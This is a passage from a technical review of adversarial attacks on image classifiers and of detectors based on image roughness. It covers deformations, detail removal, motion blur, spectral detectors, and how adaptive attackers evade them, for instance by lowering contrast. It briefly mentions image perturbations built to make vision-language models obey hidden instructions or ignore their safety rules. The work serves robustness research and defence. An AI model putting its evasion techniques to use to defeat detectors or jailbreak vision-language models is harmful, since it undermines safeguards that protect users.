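To make this exact, suppose τ has a Lipschitz constant L below 1. This means that two points a distance r apart have displacements that differ by at most Lr, so the picture never folds over itself. At each point, the map from u to u + τ(u) stretches distances by between s₂ and s₁, and both factors lie between 1 − L and 1 + L. By the chain rule, the map multiplies the length of the image's gradient by a factor between s₂ and s₁. It also multiplies small areas by s₁s₂, so a change of variables in the integral

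TV(x) = ∫ |∇x(u)| du

divides by that amount. Each piece of the integral therefore changes by a factor between s₂/(s₁s₂) = 1/s₁ and s₁/(s₁s₂) = 1/s₂. If we ignore what happens at the border of the image,

TV(x)/(1 + L) ≤ TV(x^τ) ≤ TV(x)/(1 − L)

For L = 0.05, TV can change by about 5% either way. By the same reasoning, squared-gradient energy can change by about 10%.

The bound uses the true length of the gradient, and for L = 0.05 it allows a change of about 7%. The pixel formula from earlier adds vertical and horizontal differences separately, so its result depends on an edge's direction. Rotating a vertical edge by 30 degrees leaves the integral unchanged but raises the pixel formula's score by 37%.

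For a real attack, the tightness of the bound depends on how smooth the displacement field is. Alaifari and colleagues ran ADef on Inception-v3 with filters of several widths. The last column of the table is a rough estimate, calculated as if the largest displacement were the peak of a single bump as wide as the double blur.

| Filter width (standard deviation, pixels) | Success | Mean largest displacement (pixels) | Mean largest pixel change | Possible change in TV |
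|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.12% | 0.53 | 0.16 | No useful limit |
| 1 | 98.94% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −20% to +35% |
| 2 | 95.91% | 0.77 | 0.26 | −14% to +20% |
| 4 | 86.66% | 0.96 | 0.31 | −9% to +12% |
| 8 | 67.54% | 1.17 | 0.37 | −6% to +7% |

With narrow filters, the bound allows a noticeable rise in TV. The real change is probably much smaller, because the bound is calculated as if the whole field were as steep as its steepest part. With the widest filter, the limits are tight, but the attack succeeds only about two-thirds of the time. The 3-pixel cap causes part of that drop in success. Alaifari and colleagues say the cap may be too strict for smooth fields, since a gentle bend of several pixels can be hard to see.

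Unlike an added pattern, a deformation leaves the inside of a uniform area uniform.

### Interpolation

The bound treats the image as continuous, but a real deformation has to estimate values between pixels. ADef and stAdv both use bilinear interpolation, which takes a weighted average of the four nearest pixels. For a shift by a fraction a of a pixel along a row, the new value is

(1 − a) xᵢ + a xᵢ₊₁

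so each new difference between neighbours is an average of two old ones. Neither TV nor squared-gradient energy can rise, except possibly at the border. At a = ½, a pattern that alternates at every pixel disappears, and one that repeats every four pixels loses half of its power. Even a shift of a tenth of a pixel reduces the amplitude of the alternating pattern by 20%.

When the displacement varies across the image, the same averaging tends to smooth the image, but the guarantee no longer holds. Bicubic interpolation, another common method, gives some pixels negative weights and can overshoot next to an edge. The table shows what each method does to the eight-pixel row from earlier, which jumps once from 0.2 to 0.8. We assume the row continues unchanged beyond both ends.

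| Change to the row | TV of the row | E of the row | TV of the difference | E of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0 | 0 |
| Shift by one pixel | 0.60 | 0.36 | 1.20 | 0.72 |
| Shift by half a pixel, bilinear | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| Shift by half a pixel, bicubic | 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.68 | 0.19 |

The displacement field is perfectly smooth in every case in the table, but the difference between the shifted and original rows always contains a sharp spike where the edge moved. The shifted row is never rougher than the original by squared-gradient energy, and only bicubic interpolation makes it rougher by TV.

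### Deformation attacks from 2025 and 2026

*SRAW-Attack* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) deforms radar images of ten kinds of vehicle. It places nine control points on a 3-by-3 grid, moves them by following the gradient, and uses thin-plate splines, a smooth form of interpolation, to move the rest of the image with them. The central point, where the vehicle is, can't move as far as the eight around it. The whole deformation depends on only 18 numbers, two for each control point, so it can't contain fine detail.

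The attack fooled eight networks on 78.6% of images on average, compared with 73.0% for PGD and 74.1% for the best of the other attacks tested. It also did better than PGD against both transformers. PGD usually succeeds far more often when it has full access to an undefended network, so the comparison may overstate the deformation's advantage.

The results under JPEG compression are more informative about fine detail. On a ResNet, compression reduced PGD's success rate from 79.1% to 46.2%, but the deformation's only from 81.7% to 78.6%. We would expect this if the deformation did not rely on faint added detail. However, radar images are very grainy, and Zhang and colleagues use bicubic interpolation, so it is uncertain whether the deformed images were smoother than the originals.

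Defences designed for added perturbations also work less well against other changes. Purification, one such defence, uses an image generator to clean an image before it is classified. *NAPPure* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested defences on images of traffic signs against blurring, partial covering and deformation. Average accuracy was 43.2% with standard purification and 33.8% with adversarial training. The paper's own method, which is given the type of change to undo and estimates its details, averaged 70.8%.

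*Segment Anything with Robust Uncertainty-Accuracy Correlation* (2026) uses deformation to train a model that outlines objects. A second network learns harmful deformations with a bounded displacement, and the method applies the same displacement field to the image and the correct outline so that they still match.

### Removing detail

*AdvDrop* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2021) fools classifiers by removing information, using the same steps as JPEG compression. The attack cuts an image into 8×8-pixel blocks, uses the cosine transform to express each as a sum of waves, and rounds each wave's strength to a multiple of a step size. Waves much weaker than the step disappear. The step sizes start at 1, and the attack adjusts them using the sign of the gradient, up to a limit ε above the starting value. Because rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, the attack replaces it during the search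 with a smooth curve that gradually sharpens into a staircase.

The attack was tested on 2,000 ImageNet photographs that a ResNet50 labelled correctly. With ε = 20, it changed the label of 98.55% of them and produced a chosen wrong label for 97.20%. With ε = 100, both rates were at least 99.95%. At ε = 20, any single wave that vanished from a block had a root-mean-square strength of at most about 1.3 grey levels.

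Duan and colleagues report no roughness scores. Their attacked images took up less storage, 36.32% less on average at ε = 100, whereas PGD made images larger. File size is an indirect sign of roughness, because irregular detail takes more data to store. They also found that the attack removed mostly high frequencies, often from textured areas such as a penguin's plumage. Some roughness measures could still rise in places, because rounding makes some frequencies stronger and can create jumps at block borders, as JPEG compression does.

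The removed detail is itself rough, so this is another attack with a rough perturbation. What matters for the image is the cross term in the formula for squared-gradient energy. If an attack removed certain cosine waves from a whole image and left all others alone, the result would be

E(x + δ) = E(x) − E(δ)

An unrelated perturbation with the same roughness would raise the energy by E(δ) on average, and a whole-pixel shift leaves it unchanged.

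Losing fine detail does not by itself explain the errors. When Duan and colleagues deleted all the high-frequency content from the photographs without optimising anything, the network still labelled 86.50% of them correctly. When they ran the attack with ordinary rounding, which gives the search no useful gradient, it succeeded only 5% of the time. As in the comparison with random noise, the attack works because it selects changes that affect the classifier's score.

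JPEG compression is a weak defence against attacks that remove detail, since it can only remove more detail. At the best quality setting, it recovered fewer than 30% of the attacked images. *Imperceptible Adversarial Attack via Invertible Neural Networks* (2022) describes an attack that removes detail belonging to the original class and adds detail from a target class.

### Motion blur

Blurring removes detail, and cameras also blur images by accident. The attack in *Watch out! Motion is Blurring the Vision of Your Deep Neural Networks* (Guo, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2020) shifts the main object and the background along separate paths and averages the shifted copies, using the gradient to choose the paths and the weight of each copy. It fooled Inception-v3 on 65.6% of images, compared with 34.7% for an ordinary Gaussian blur and 97.8% for MI-FGSM, a strong additive attack.

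Within the object or the background, every pixel gets the same weights, so averaging can't raise TV there, apart from effects at the borders. Guo and colleagues also tried separate weights for every pixel. The success rate rose to 89.2%, but the results looked like added noise. Each new pixel was still an average of nearby ones, but neighbouring pixels could have very different weights, which roughens a textured area.

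Real camera movement can produce the smoother kind of blur. In a driving simulator, Guo and colleagues calculated a harmful path for each of 70 cars and moved the camera along it while taking pictures. The blurred pictures fooled Inception-v3 85.3% of the time, but three other networks less than 15% of the time. The blur is often easy to see, so many of these images are not adversarial examples if the definition requires them to look nearly unchanged.

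### Are these attacks outside the hypothesis?

An attack that changes a pixel by 52 grey levels exceeds the usual perturbation budgets, so it can't refute a claim that names one of those budgets. For example, nothing in this section contradicts the claim that PGD at 8/255 makes photographs rougher.

Most versions of the idea are broader, though, and the budget only approximates what a person can see. Engstrom and colleagues point out that images with a small pixel distance between them look alike, but so can images with a large one. Shifting a sharp black-and-white edge by one pixel gives an ℓ∞ distance of 1, the largest possible. Nan and colleagues note that any transformation can be written as an added difference, so only the size limit separates deformations from other attacks, and even that separation depends on the norm. The image-quality scores that Zhang and colleagues report for their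 radar images correspond to typical changes of similar size, about 8 grey levels for the deformation and 7 for PGD.

Deformations might still exploit a separate weakness, which would be a better reason to set them aside. The evidence is mixed. Alaifari and colleagues found that training two MNIST networks against PGD reduced ADef's success rate from over 99% to 7% for one and 20% for the other, so the weaknesses seem to overlap there. On CIFAR-10, Engstrom and colleagues found that similar training raised accuracy under attack by rotations and shifts only from 2.8% to 6.0%.

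The objection is strongest for large rotations and visible blur. A photograph tilted by 30 degrees looks different from the original, and a network may misclassify it simply because its training set contained few tilted photographs. When Engstrom and colleagues trained on the worst of ten random rotations and shifts of each image, accuracy under attack rose from 3% to 71% on CIFAR-10 and from 31% to 53% on ImageNet. Moving pixels by half a pixel or removing faint texture tests the hypothesis better, because the image still looks almost the same.

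The budget, which limits how far each pixel can change, does little to help detect attacks. A detector can't check that limit without the original image, so an attacker has no reason to stay within it.

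## Can a roughness score detect adversarial examples?

Roughness scores can detect strong, familiar attacks on a familiar collection of images, sometimes with almost no errors. They work much less well on small perturbations, and ordinary image processing can cause false alarms. An attacker who knows how the score works can probably evade detection.

### Detectors from 2016 to 2018

In *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, Hendrycks and Gimpel express an image in principal components and divide each coefficient by its standard deviation across the training images. Their score is the variance of the last coefficients (from the 2,500th of 3,072 onwards for CIFAR-10). For FGSM with a step of 10/255, the AUC (the chance that a random attacked image scores higher than a random clean one) was 1.00 on Tiny ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and MNIST. For an attack that takes repeated steps of 1/255,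 it was 0.92 on Tiny ImageNet, 0.93 on CIFAR-10 and 1.00 on MNIST.

Every FGSM digit from MNIST scored more than ten billion standard deviations above the clean average, but Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, attribute this to a quirk of the dataset. MNIST digits sit in the middle of a black square, so the pixels near the border are black in almost every image, and the last principal components consist mostly of those pixels. The detector divides each component's coefficient by its standard deviation, which is tiny for these components. Any grey speck near the border therefore produces an enormous value, and random noise would set off the detector just as easily as an adversarial perturbation.

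Kumar adds up the energy in an image's weak singular values and flags the image if the total is unusually high or low. The limits are set so that about 10% of clean images are flagged. The test flagged every attacked MNIST digit at perturbation budgets from 0.01 to 0.3. On CIFAR-10, it flagged 90% of attacked images at a budget of 0.01 but only 78% to 81% at 0.3. This decline is strange, because a larger perturbation should raise the total further. Perhaps the CIFAR-10 figures count the images that the test passed as clean, not the images it flagged. The test passes about 90% of unaltered images, so it would also pass about 90% of images with a negligible perturbation, and fewer as the perturbation grew.

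Schöttle and colleagues tested their steganalysis filter on MNIST digits attacked with PGD. They set the threshold at the highest score among 50,000 clean training digits and had no false alarms on the test set. The table shows the share of attacked digits that the filter caught.

| Budget | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.10 | 52.9% | 0% |
| 0.15 | 98.2% | 0.1% |
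| 0.20 | 100% | 0.9% |
| 0.30 | 100% | 4.7% |
| 0.40 | 100% | 84.8% |

According to Schöttle and colleagues, attacks on the adversarially trained network change pixels more uniformly, so each pixel can still be predicted from its neighbours. This fits the shift towards low frequencies that other researchers found after adversarial training. The trained network withstands small perturbations, and the filter catches large ones. Together they flagged or correctly labelled at least 96% of attacked digits at every budget, but the attack did not try to avoid the filter.

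### Detectors that use the Fourier spectrum

In *SpectralDefense*, Harder, Pfreundt and colleagues (2021) trained logistic regression to detect attacked images from the magnitudes of all their Fourier coefficients, without any information about the network under attack. They used about 8,000 pairs of clean and attacked images from CIFAR-10 and about 7,000 from CIFAR-100, and trained a separate detector for each attack on a VGG-16 network. The FGSM and PGD attacks had a perturbation budget of 0.03.

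| Attack | AUC on CIFAR-10 | AUC on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.997 | 0.984 |
| PGD | 0.979 | 0.951 |
| DeepFool | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.56 | 0.55 |

The detector did little better than guessing against DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, which look for the smallest perturbation that fools the network. It transferred well between similar attacks: after training on FGSM, PGD or BIM (which repeats small FGSM steps), it had an AUC of at least 0.97 on the other two. Harder and colleagues did not test whether it transfers from these attacks to DeepFool or Carlini-Wagner. Their second detector reached an AUC of 0.92 to 0.93 against those two on CIFAR-10, but it measures activity inside the network rather than the image's roughness.

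Harder and colleagues also concluded that attacks show up mainly in the middle frequencies, a view that Reid and colleagues repeat. The evidence is a test in which the detector used only part of the spectrum. For BIM, the AUC was 0.54 with positions 0 to 8 in the list of coefficients, 0.98 with 8 to 16, 0.99 with 16 to 24, and 0.59 with 24 to 32. But the middle of this list doesn't hold the middle frequencies. In the formula that Harder and colleagues give, position 0 is the average brightness and position 16 is the finest wave along a row. After that the frequencies fall again, so positions 24 to 32 are about as coarse as 0 to 8. If they used this order, the useful positions hold the highest frequencies. Some programs rearrange the list, and in that case those positions hold the lowest frequencies.

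### How detection fades as the budget shrinks

Lorenz, Harder and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting AutoAttack Perturbations in the Frequency Domain*, trained similar detectors on images attacked with AutoAttack. They report a detection accuracy of 99.3% on ImageNet at a budget of 8/255, but this is only the share of attacks caught. They don't state the false-alarm rate. We can estimate it from the F1 score, which they do report and which combines missed attacks with false alarms. If half of the test images were clean and the detector caught a share t of the attacks, the false-alarm rate is

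2t/F1 − t − 1

| Budget | CIFAR-10: caught | CIFAR-10: false alarms | ImageNet: caught | ImageNet: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 100% | 4% | 99.3% | 29% |
| 4/255 | 99.7% | 13% | 91.3% | 45% |
| 2/255 | 94.7% | 28% | 72.0% | 67% |
| 1/255 | 77.3% | 41% | 56.3% | 55% |

At a perturbation budget of 1/255, the ImageNet detector flags clean and attacked photographs about equally often. AutoAttack still fools the undefended network on 99.9% of photographs at that budget, so an attacker does not need the larger perturbations that are easy to detect. But on CIFAR-10, limiting the budget to 1/255 lowers the success rate to 49.6%.

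The difference between the datasets probably comes partly from the clean images. Large photographs vary more in focus, texture and processing than 32-by-32 images that a single team shrank in the same way, and this variation makes a faint perturbation harder to detect.

### FeatureLens: 51 measurements of an image

In December 2025, Yang and colleagues introduced FeatureLens, which combines 51 image features. Nine describe the Fourier spectrum, and 39 describe brightness gradients, including a 36-bin histogram of their directions. The other three are the density of edges, an average texture response, and a score for how far the image's features lie from those of a set of normal images. A small classifier with 1,000 to 30,000 parameters uses these features to decide whether the image is adversarial.

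For each attack, Yang and colleagues used 3,000 attacked and 3,000 clean images, and kept 20% for testing. The detector's accuracy was between 97.8% and 99.9% when it was trained and tested on the same attack, but fell as low as 86.2% when it was tested on an attack not used in training.

That worst result came from a detector trained on Carlini-Wagner images and tested on DAmageNet, a collection of adversarial images based on ImageNet. Its AUC was still 0.99, so it nearly always ranked attacked images above clean ones, but its threshold was in the wrong place. If almost all the errors were missed attacks, it missed about 28% of the attacked images. Moving the threshold would solve the problem, but a defender can't tell where to move it without examples of the new attack.

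FeatureLens was 99.7% accurate against Carlini-Wagner, while the Fourier detector of Harder and colleagues was 54.7% accurate against the same attack on CIFAR-10. Better features and different images may explain some of this gap. However, FeatureLens was only 86.8% accurate on another set of ImageNet photographs, which had been perturbed to make vision-language models obey harmful requests. Those perturbations had a budget of 16/255 and should have been much easier to see. The clean and Carlini-Wagner images might also have differed in some way unrelated to the attack, such as how the researchers resized or saved them. One could check this by running clean images through the whole attack program with the perturbation set to zero.

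### Comparing a model's response before and after blurring

In January 2026 Nie and colleagues proposed Contrastive Spectral Rectification, a defence for CLIP that includes a detector. The detector blurs the image and compares CLIP's internal descriptions of the two versions:

C(x) = cos( f(x), f(G(x)) )

Here f gives CLIP's description of an image as a list of numbers, G is a Gaussian low-pass filter, and cos is the cosine of the angle between the two descriptions. If C(x) is below 0.85, the program treats the image as adversarial and tries to repair it.

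This tests how much the model depends on fine detail, rather than how much the image contains. A photograph of gravel loses most of its texture when blurred, but if CLIP still describes it as gravel, C(x) stays high. The score should therefore be less sensitive to natural texture than TV or high-frequency energy, and faint random noise hardly affects it.

Against PGD with a budget of only 1/255, the detector had an AUC above 0.95 on each of 15 datasets, and mostly between 0.98 and 0.99. At the same budget, the detector that Lorenz and colleagues built from Fourier spectra was no better than chance on ImageNet. The two studies attacked different networks, so the comparison is imprecise, but it suggests that the model's response to blurring is a far better sign of an attack than the image's roughness. The check raises the time for a clean image only from 3.4 to 4.2 milliseconds.

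The method only works if blurring removes the misleading part of the perturbation. Nie and colleagues tried an attack that changes an image's colours with smooth curves. The attack cut CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet from 63.9% to 2.2%, and the full defence raised it only to 3.7%. Because the colour change survives the blur, both descriptions are wrong in the same way.

### Do attacks add high frequencies or remove them?

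Yang and colleagues write that perturbations tend to amplify high frequencies. Zhong, Sharma and colleagues (2026) assume the opposite in *DE-FIVE*, citing Lorenz and colleagues for the claim that attacks on convolutional networks markedly weaken high-frequency components. The system in *DE-FIVE* is meant to detect malicious image prompts, which are images perturbed to make a vision-language model follow hidden instructions or ignore its safety rules.

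Lorenz and colleagues report no such weakening. They found strong, systematic changes in the spectrum of the perturbations and trained their detector on examples to recognize which changes indicate an attack. Such a detector can work whether the high frequencies rise or fall.

DE-FIVE instead averages two fixed measures. The first is the energy at high frequencies divided by the energy at low ones. The second is a version of spectral entropy without the usual minus sign:

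Σ q log q

where q is each frequency's share of the total amplitude. Zhong and colleagues write that this number is closer to zero when the spectrum is more spread out, but the reverse is true. Four equally strong frequencies give 4 × ¼ × ln ¼ = −1.39, while a single frequency gives 0. If an image becomes rougher, its energy ratio usually rises and its entropy term usually falls, so the two measures partly cancel. Zhong and colleagues don't state whether malicious images scored higher or lower than clean ones, so their results can't settle which way these attacks move the high frequencies.

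The energy ratio, the simpler of the two roughness scores, had an AUC of only 0.65 to 0.67. If the scores for clean and adversarial images follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.66 means detecting about 14% of attacks at a 5% false-alarm rate. The entropy term alone reached an AUC of 0.83 to 0.84, and averaging the two scores raised it to about 0.87.

Most of the full system's performance comes from a second detector, which hides random parts of the image and measures how the model's visual description changes. Alone, it had an AUC of 0.92 to 0.93, and adding the Fourier score raised this to about 0.95. Zhong and colleagues chose the weights that did best in the same experiments, so the 0.95 may be slightly too high. One of their two test sets contained only 25 clean images.

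Reid and colleagues attacked super-resolvers in September 2026. The attack added high-frequency power to the output of EDSR and SwinIR but mostly removed it from that of SRCNN, so the direction of the change matters here too. Their detector takes the average power in 256 frequency ranges as input.

| Training data | Accuracy on SRCNN | Accuracy on EDSR | Accuracy on SwinIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same super-resolver only | 84.5% | 97.0% | 96.2% |
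| The other two super-resolvers | 50.0% | 96.6% | 86.4% |
| All three | 85.6% | 98.5% | 96.2% |

Training the detector on all three super-resolvers fixed its failure on SRCNN, because it could then learn that unusually low power can also indicate an attack. But a detector trained this way is recognising the spectra of particular attacks, and a rule that treats rough images as suspicious would still fail on SRCNN.

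### Finding patches with local total variation

A patch attack changes one small area of an image, and the change there can be as large as the attacker wants. The patch is usually visible, so most patched images don't meet the strict definition of an adversarial example. But a visible patch can still go unnoticed on an automatic camera, because there may be nobody looking at its pictures.

Measuring TV in small windows can reveal a patch that barely affects the total. Suppose neighbouring pixels differ by 0.05 on average in a photograph and by 0.30 in a patch added to it. A 32-by-32 patch covers 2% of a 224-by-224 image, so it raises the TV of the whole image by only about 10%, but TV within the patch is six times as high as in its surroundings.

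Checking many windows also gives more chances for a false alarm. The photograph contains 49 separate windows of this size. If each clean window independently had a 1% chance of being flagged, 39% of clean photographs would set off a false alarm. Keeping the false-alarm rate at 5% per photograph would require a rate of about 0.1% per window, but clean windows that contain printed text, leaves or a patterned shirt can be very rough.

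An attacker can also make a patch smooth by penalising its TV, as other attacks do for perturbations of the whole image. Nie and colleagues tested a 32-by-32 corner patch made without this penalty. With their defence, CLIP was 57.3% accurate on the patched images, compared with 62.5% on clean ones, which suggests that this patch relied largely on detail that blurring removes.

### False alarms from ordinary processing

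Sharpening can have the same effect on TV as an attack. Take the earlier row of eight pixels with a single jump from 0.2 to 0.8. A common way to sharpen it is to subtract a blurred copy from the original and add half of the difference back. With the three-pixel blur ¼, ½, ¼, the row becomes

0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.125, 0.875, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8

Its TV rises from 0.60 to 0.90, the same increase that an alternating perturbation of 0.03 caused in that row. Many phones and photo editors sharpen pictures automatically.

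Camera noise also raises roughness scores. Independent noise with a standard deviation of four grey levels adds the same squared-gradient energy on average as a perturbation that moves each pixel up or down at random by four levels (4/255), so no threshold on that score can separate the two.

Resizing an image can hide an attack from a roughness detector. Suppose the detector is calibrated on photographs whose neighbouring pixels differ by 0.05 on average. Smoothly enlarging such a photograph to twice its width and height reduces this difference to about 0.025. Random changes of ±4/255 then add at most 0.016 on average, giving a total of at most about 0.041, so the attacked enlargement is still smoother than an ordinary clean photograph. Shrinking a large, slightly blurred photograph increases the differences between neighbouring pixels and could trigger a false alarm.

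JPEG compression usually removes fine detail, so it can make the detector classify an attacked image as clean without fully undoing the attack. Compression can also skew training. If the clean training images are JPEG files and the attacked ones are not, the detector can score well just by detecting compression. It would then flag clean images in other formats and might miss attacked images that had been compressed.

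To find out how serious these problems are, one would have to run each detector on non-adversarial images that are noisy, sharpened, resized or compressed, and report false alarms separately for each type. Nie and colleagues partly did this with their noise test, but they didn't report a false-alarm rate.

### When attacks are rare

Most of these studies test detectors on equal numbers of clean and attacked images. In use, attacks may be far rarer. Suppose a detector catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 5% of clean images, and one image in 1,000 is an attack. Out of 100,000 images:

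- 100 are attacks, and the detector catches 95 of them.
- 99,900 are clean, and it flags 4,995 of them.

Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms, or 1.9%, are correct. With equal numbers of clean and attacked images, 95% of the alarms would be correct.

For half of its alarms to be correct, the detector would have to flag fewer than one in 1,000 clean images. This is hard even for a detector with an excellent AUC. If the scores of clean and adversarial images follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUC of 0.98 catches 90% of attacks when it flags 5% of clean images, but only 43% when it flags 0.1%.

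Small test sets can't show whether a detector meets this target. With 25 clean images, a single false alarm is a rate of 4%. If a test on n clean images produces no false alarms, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n (at 95% confidence), so confirming a limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean images. Schöttle and colleagues used 10,000 clean test digits, which is enough, but FeatureLens was tested on only about 600 clean images per attack.

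A false-alarm rate as high as 5% may be acceptable if the system responds to an alarm by running a slower, more accurate check. Nie and colleagues use their detector in roughly this way. Clean photographs that fail the test go through the repair step, and CLIP's average accuracy on clean images falls by only 0.7 percentage points. False alarms would matter much more if the system blocked the image or called a human reviewer.

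### Attackers who know about the detector

In an adaptive attack, the attacker adds a penalty for a suspicious score to the loss and searches for a perturbation that fools both the classifier and the detector. A single roughness score adds little protection, because it places only one condition on an image with more than 150,000 values.

For squared-gradient energy, the attacker doesn't even need a new search. Multiplying an image's contrast by a factor of 1 − c multiplies its energy by (1 − c)². For a perturbation unrelated to the image, the energy returns to its original value when

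(1 − c)² = 1 − E(δ)/E(x)

In the earlier example, a photograph's neighbouring pixels differ by 0.1 (root mean square), and every pixel is moved up or down at random. At a budget of 4/255, lowering the contrast by about 2.5% cancels the added roughness, and at 8/255 it takes about 10%. A viewer without the original would hardly notice the 2.5% reduction. Lowering the contrast may push some pixels over the budget, but the detector can't check this without the original. To evade scores that ignore contrast, such as the spectral slope, an attacker would instead need a slight blur or a smoother perturbation.

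Hendrycks and Gimpel tried to evade their own detector by searching for adversarial images whose late coefficients had a variance within one standard deviation of the clean average. The search found no such MNIST digits and failed for 92% of the CIFAR-10 images. This was a better test than many later papers offer, but the search may have missed images that would meet the constraint. Hendrycks and Gimpel warned that future attacks might bypass all of their detectors.

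The following year, Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers and broke all of them, using a loss function suited to each one. They succeeded with and without full access to the defence, and many of the detectors missed even attacks that were not designed to evade them. They concluded that the properties researchers had believed to be intrinsic to adversarial examples were not intrinsic.

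None of the four recent papers includes an attack on its own detector in its main experiments. FeatureLens is tested on attacks it was not trained on, and Nie and colleagues vary the attacker's goal, but the attacker does not try to lower the detection score in either case. Harder and colleagues had already listed such adaptive attacks as an open question for their Fourier detectors in 2021.

An attack on Nie and colleagues' detector would be easy to set up, since an attacker can compute the gradient of C(x) as easily as that of the loss. The attacker would then also have to mislead CLIP about the blurred image, which requires a mostly low-frequency perturbation. Low-frequency attacks on CLIP need a much larger perturbation budget, so the detector would probably make attacks more visible without preventing them.

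### Why reliable detection would be such a strong result

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that a detector robust to attacks at distance ε could be turned into a classifier robust to attacks at distance ε/2.

The proof starts with a classifier and detector that work perfectly together at distance ε. They label a clean image x correctly and accept it, and any image within ε of x either gets the correct label or sets off the detector. Now an attacker submits an image x′ within ε/2 of x.

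1. Search all the images within ε/2 of x′ for one that the detector accepts. There is always at least one, because x itself is among them.
2. Call the accepted image z. It is within ε/2 of x′, which is within ε/2 of x, so z is within ε of x.
3. Since the detector accepted z, the classifier must label it correctly. Give x′ the same label.

The search is computationally infeasible. For a CIFAR-10 image and a distance of 4/255, each of the 3,072 values can have up to 9 options, which makes up to 9³⁰⁷² images, a number with more than 2,900 digits. The resulting classifier is therefore only theoretical, but it needs no more training data than the detector did.

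Researchers can use this to check whether a claim about a detector is plausible. Suppose the CIFAR-10 detector of Lorenz and colleagues caught every attack at 8/255, including attacks designed to evade it. Their network was 94% accurate on clean images and the detector's false-alarm rate was about 4%, so the theoretical classifier would label at least about 90% of images correctly under any attack at 4/255. Lorenz and colleagues tested only attacks that were not designed to evade the detector, so their results do not imply that such a classifier exists.

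Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the claimed results implied a classifier far more robust than any that researchers had built. Most of these detectors would probably fail against an attack designed to evade them, although a classifier that robust could exist.

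## Does roughness explain why the classifier errs?

Roughness does not explain the classifier's errors in general, because very rough noise usually leaves the label unchanged and smooth perturbations can change it. It could still explain many errors in practice. If it does, smoothing an attacked image should restore the right label, networks that rely less on fine detail should be harder to fool, and random noise should cause about as many errors as an equally rough attack.

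### Does smoothing restore the right label?

In *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016) tried JPEG compression, one of the simplest ways to remove fine detail. They used FGSM to attack ImageNet photographs on OverFeat, a 2013 network that labelled 58% of the clean versions correctly. They then saved the attacked images as JPEG files at quality 75 out of 100.

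| Budget | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy after compression | Share of lost accuracy recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 23% | 48% | 71% |
| 5/255 | 11% | 26% | 32% |
| 10/255 | 9% | 17% | 16% |

Compression undid most of the damage at the smallest perturbation budget but little of it at the largest. To check whether any disturbance of similar size would have helped, Dziugaite and colleagues took the changes that compression made to each image attacked at 1/255, shuffled them among the pixels, and added them to the attacked image. The shuffled changes lowered accuracy to 7%, whereas compression had raised it to 48%. Compression therefore helps because of where its changes fall. But the shuffled changes add roughness while the real ones mostly remove it, so we can't tell from this control whether compression worked by smoothing the image or by undoing the particular pattern that misled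 the network. Dziugaite and colleagues write that they do not yet understand why compression works.

At quality 75, the standard JPEG settings round the strengths of the finest waves in each block to multiples of about 50 grey levels. If FGSM moves pixels up or down by 10 levels almost at random, it changes the strength of each wave by about 10 levels, so rounding should erase most of the perturbation's finest waves wherever the photograph is smooth. The network still got only 17% of the images right at 10/255, which suggests that the remaining coarser waves were enough to cause the errors. The estimate of what rounding erases is rough, because FGSM's signs are not fully random.

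The total-variation defence of Guo and colleagues smooths more directly. It keeps a random half of the pixels in the image x and searches for an image z that matches them but has low TV:

minimise ‖M ⊙ (z − x)‖₂ + λ · TV(z)

Here M is 1 for the pixels it keeps and 0 for the others. The weight λ, set to 0.03, controls how strongly the search favours a low TV. The classifier then labels z instead of x.

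They tested this on a ResNet-50 that was 76% accurate on clean ImageNet photographs. Four attacks (FGSM, its iterative version, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner) fooled the undefended network on most or nearly all images, and minimising total variation restored accuracy to between 30% and 40%. They also retrained the network on smoothed images and tested it with attacks that did not account for the smoothing step. Accuracy was 31% under FGSM and 48% under Carlini-Wagner, compared with 66% on clean images.

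A defence that does not target roughness did better in the first of these tests. It cut 30 random crops from each image, enlarged them to full size and averaged the network's predictions, which gave an accuracy of 40% to 60%. Enlarging a 90-pixel crop to 224 pixels stretches the perturbation by a factor of about two and a half without removing it, so it no longer lines up with the network as the attacker intended. The comparison favours cropping somewhat, because the network was trained on random crops.

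Guo and colleagues expected their TV defence to be hard to attack, because it is random and difficult to differentiate. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found a way around both obstacles. If g is the smoothing step and f the classifier, they run g as usual but compute the gradient as if g left the image unchanged:

∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at g(x)

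They then averaged this gradient over many random choices of pixels. They bypassed all five of the image transformations that Guo and colleagues tested, including JPEG compression and TV minimisation. Even with the strongest of these defences, an InceptionV3 network's accuracy fell to 0%, and the network gave the attacker's chosen label every time. The perturbation's ℓ2 norm was about 1% of the image's, which for an ordinary photograph is a typical change of roughly one grey level.

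In this attack, the program smooths the image before classification, and the classifier still errs. We can conclude that smoothing restored the labels earlier because those attacks were not designed to withstand it. We can't conclude that the perturbations in this attack were smooth, since the smoothed image may keep some fine detail and Athalye and colleagues report no roughness scores.

### Why recovery is weak evidence about the cause

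An error can be easy to undo even if fine detail played only a small part in it. Let m be the margin by which the correct label wins on a clean image, and suppose an attack lowers the correct label's lead by (1 + κ)m, so that it ends up κm past the decision boundary. If smoothing preserves a share q of the perturbation's effect, the right label returns when

q(1 + κ) < 1

An attack that searches for the smallest perturbation stops just past the decision boundary. With κ = 0.02, removing 2% of the perturbation's effect restores the original label, and the other 98% could come from broad, smooth shading.

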